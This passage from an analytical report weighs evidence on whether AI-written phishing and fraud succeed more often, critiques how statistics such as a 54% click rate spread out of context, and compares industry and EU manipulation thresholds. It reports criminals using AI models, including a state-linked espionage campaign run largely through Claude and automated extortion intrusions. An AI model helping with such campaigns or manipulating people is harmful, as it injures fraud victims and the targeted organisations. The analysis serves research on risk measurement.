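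Volume can change quickly for reasons unrelated to persuasion. Tycoon2FA was a criminal subscription service that let customers get past MFA by capturing victims' login sessions as they signed in. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) links it to nearly 100,000 compromised organisations since 2023. In early 2026, Microsoft, Europol and other partners seized 330 of its web domains. Microsoft attributes part of the subsequent decline in several phishing techniques to this seizure, which may have lowered both N and F without making any email less convincing. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that phishing rose sharply again at the end of the third quarter.

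Microsoft says that Tycoon2FA generated tens of millions of emails a month and, at its peak, accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked. But tens of millions would be at most about 4% of the 2.4 billion phishing emails that Microsoft detected in June 2026. The company must be counting different things in the two cases, so its volume figures are comparable only within the same series.

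MFA can have a larger effect than any of the training programmes in earlier sections. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) states that modern MFA reduces the risk of identity compromise by more than 99%. This figure probably reflects protection against password guessing more than against phishing, because guessing made up over 97% of the identity attacks Microsoft recorded between April and June 2025. MFA that relies on codes gives much less protection against a service like Tycoon2FA.

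Some attacks credited to AI depend on a weakness at this later stage. Campus Technology's *Researchers* (2026) describes a campaign in which criminals used AI to tailor emails to victims' jobs and automated the rest of the attack. The article says this made the attack more successful. But victims also entered a code through Microsoft's genuine login system, which gave the attackers access without a password. The higher success rate may therefore have come from the login trick, and the AI-written emails may have added little.

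### How often criminals write with AI

Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda measured how often criminals use AI in real malicious email. By April 2025, criminals were using it in 51% of spam messages and 14% of business email compromise attacks, according to Channel Insider. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as someone such as a boss or supplier, often to obtain a payment.

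Emails aren't labelled as written by a person or by AI, so the researchers assumed that people had written those sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used these emails to train and check software that detects AI-written text. The software will miss AI text that a criminal has edited heavily, and may flag human text polished with a writing tool.

The sample also contains only emails that Barracuda detected. If AI helps phishing emails get past filters, AI's share of the phishing that people receive could be higher than 14%.

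Wei Hao, the Barracuda study's lead author, said in TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that attackers mainly use AI to evade spam filters and remove grammatical errors. Barracuda found the AI-written emails more formal and better written, but they did not seem more urgent or emotionally manipulative. The study is good evidence that criminals use AI, but it did not measure whether more recipients clicked, so it provides little evidence about whether AI made the attacks more successful.

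### What breach records show

The 2026 edition of Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, according to Decarne's *The attack surface is scaling*. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches. This was the first time in 19 years that software flaws had overtaken stolen passwords. A more persuasive email would not help an attacker who gets in this way.

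A collection of breaches contains only successful attacks, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it. A breach record shows how an intruder got in, but usually not whether a person or a model wrote the email. The 2026 edition uses data from 2025, so it misses the effect of newer models.

Phishing's share also depends on which stage of an attack is counted. In Microsoft's 2025 report, phishing accounted for 35% of the entry methods in warnings that the company's security experts sent to customers, but only 6% of the cases that its incident response team handled. Later defences may have stopped many phishing attacks before they became serious. The 6% may also be an undercount, because the team found no entry point in 20% of its cases and attributed another 11% to attackers using valid accounts. Some of these cases may have started with a phishing email.

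Decarne's summary of the Verizon report comes closest to comparing attackers' use of AI with their success. AI-written text in malicious email had doubled, but phishing had not become measurably more successful. This is some evidence against a dramatic effect, but a moderate one could easily go unnoticed. For example, if AI's share of malicious email rose from 10% to 20%, and AI emails succeeded twice as often as others, the overall success rate would rise by only 9%, which ordinary differences between lures could mask.

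Other claims about AI's effect have weaker support. Microsoft suggested in 2025 that a 32% rise in identity attacks might reflect criminals' use of AI to write convincing lures. But nearly all identity attacks were attempts to guess passwords, which doesn't require a lure.

A security company could test the effect directly by comparing AI-written and human-written emails of the same type that reached the same organisations in the same months, and tracking the clicks, stolen passwords and losses that each set led to. Criminals who use AI may also be more skilled in other ways, so the company would have to compare emails from the same groups of attackers where it could identify them.

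### What victims tell the FBI

The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 included a section on AI for the first time. The bureau received 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. Losses averaged about $40,000 per complaint.

PPC Land reports that people aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of these complaints and lost $352 million. Their average loss was about $112,000, compared with $28,000 for everyone else. Older people may lose more because they have more savings, so this difference does not show that AI is especially effective against them.

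AI-related investment fraud cost victims $632 million, or 71% of all AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Investment fraud often involves long conversations, so it is more like an AI persuasion test than like a single phishing email. AI-related business email compromise cost just over $30 million. The FBI's totals for these two crimes, with or without AI, are $8.6 billion and $3 billion, so complaints link AI to about 7% of investment fraud losses and 1% of business email compromise losses.

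The FBI depends on what people write in their complaints. Victims who don't notice that a message was AI-written won't mention AI, and the bureau says its figures may be too low for this reason. Some victims may also blame AI for a message that a person wrote.

The figure for business email compromise is almost certainly too low. If AI wrote 14% of these emails and they were as profitable as the rest, they would account for about $420 million of the $3 billion. AI-written attacks could fail more often or aim for smaller sums, which would explain part of the gap. But readers have little reason to suspect AI when an email is fluent, so most victims probably never knew that AI wrote it.

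These complaints show that criminals use AI in frauds that cost people a lot of money, but not how much less the victims would have lost if the criminals had written their own messages. The FBI did not track AI in 2024, so the complaints can't show a trend either.

### What AI developers see

AI developers can tell more reliably than victims whether criminals used AI, because some criminals use accounts on the developers' systems. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude for much of the work in an espionage campaign. The group attacked about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them.

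A developer cannot see attacks that use another company's model or one running on the criminal's own computer, like the small models in the Braunschweig study. A developer may also see a request for a phishing email without learning whether anyone fell for it. Since developers publish cases they have caught, their reports do not show what share of all attacks involve AI.

Later cases involve more automation but not necessarily more persuasion. In its summary of the 2026 *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2026) describes the first documented automated ransomware extortion attack, in July 2026. Microsoft also saw AI-run intrusions that shared elements with that attack, in which the attackers consistently got in through online services with known software flaws. It says such attacks are still few and that people still direct most complex intrusions.

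### The travels of a 54% click rate

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* of October 2025 gives a click rate of 54% for phishing emails automated with AI and 12% for ordinary ones.

Microsoft cites no source for that sentence. Two sentences later, it claims that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable and cites the 2024 preprint of Heiding and colleagues' trial with 101 volunteers. The trial found the same click rates, 54% for fully automated emails and 12% for ordinary phishing, so Microsoft's figures almost certainly come from it.

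Microsoft did not mention the volunteers or how few there were. It also left out that the human expert's targeted email did as well as the AI's, so readers would credit AI with a difference that may have come from the targeting.

The ratio of the two rates is also very imprecise, because only three people clicked on the ordinary email. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 14, and one more click on that email would have lowered the ratio from 4.7 to 3.5.

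The figure lost more of its context as it spread. Microsoft's *AI's double-edged influence* (2025), an infographic based on the report, prints the 54% between statistics on fake account creation and ransomware incidents. An endnote attributes all data to Microsoft's incident response team unless otherwise stated, and no other source appears next to the 54%. TechCabal's *AI writes better scam emails than humans; here's why that matters* (2025) then credited the finding to "Microsoft researchers".

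By April 2026, Microsoft was presenting the result as an observation of real attacks. It wrote that "we are seeing" click rates of 54% when criminals use AI for phishing, and called this a 450% increase that "changes the risk calculus for every organization". The 450% figure is also wrong, because a rise from 12% to 54% is a 350% increase.

Verizon's 2026 figures on phone-based phishing went through a similar change. The company's press release says that criminals who use fake texts and calls have a success rate 40% higher than with email phishing. Its opening summary says their success is "up 40%", which sounds like a rise over time. But a Verizon infographic states that the figure comes from phishing simulations. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* gives the median click rates as 2% for phone simulations and 1.4% for email. The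 difference is 0.6 percentage points in how often employees clicked in harmless tests.

Such errors can lead to bad decisions. A security chief who believes that AI has more than quadrupled the click rate in real attacks may spend the budget on teaching staff to spot AI-written emails. Since a click leads to loss only if the later steps of the attack succeed, it is probably better to check first whether the company's MFA would stop an attacker who already has a password.

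### Company and EU thresholds for manipulation

AI developers also have to decide when a model's ability to influence people is dangerous enough to require extra safeguards. An experiment can measure how often a model changes minds, but a threshold for serious harm also depends on how many people the model reaches and what they do afterwards.

Suppose people have 100 million conversations a day with a model and it is manipulative in 0.1% of them. If one in ten of those conversations changes the person's mind, and one in twenty of those people then acts against their own interests, the model harms 500 people a day. A persuasion test can estimate the one-in-ten figure, but the developer has to get the others from usage records and follow-up studies.

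#### Google DeepMind

In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in direct conversations, in ways that could lead to severe harm. In March 2026 King called the threshold exploratory and wrote that the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues are the basis for testing models such as Gemini 3 Pro for this risk.

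Those experiments suit the part of the threshold about changing beliefs, but they provide much less evidence about severe harm because the stakes were a few dollars at most. Google DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes subjects, such as deeply held personal beliefs. It also plans to study audio, video and images, as well as models that can act on their own.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in the second version, released in April 2025. The framework sets out how the company prepares for severe risks from its models, and the original version listed persuasion among four categories to test before release.

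OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion does not meet the framework's criteria, which require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. The company defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It argued that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, and said it would deal with its own part through rules against political manipulation and investigations of misuse.

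By this definition, phishing would not qualify even if AI wrote every email, because all the cyber fraud reported to the FBI in 2025 came to a little over $17 billion. The definition fits political manipulation less well, because the damage from a distorted election is hard to express in deaths or dollars. With persuasion left out, the framework no longer requires OpenAI to measure it before each major release, so a gradual increase in the models' influence could go unnoticed.

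#### The European Union

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, takes a position closer to Google DeepMind's. Companies can choose to sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. For the most capable models, signatories must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

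The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. It singles out extended conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, and cites the danger to democracy and fundamental rights as the reason for concern. The definition could cover a covert campaign to change voters' opinions, but usually not a phishing email to one employee.

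The AI Act bans AI systems that use deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban can apply even if only one person is harmed.

OpenAI has signed the code, so it must assess harmful manipulation for its most capable models in the EU, even though its own framework no longer covers persuasion. Under the code, each company decides how much risk is acceptable and must justify its decision. Two companies with the same test results could therefore reach different conclusions. To judge which was right, regulators would need to see each company's assumptions about exposure and later harm.
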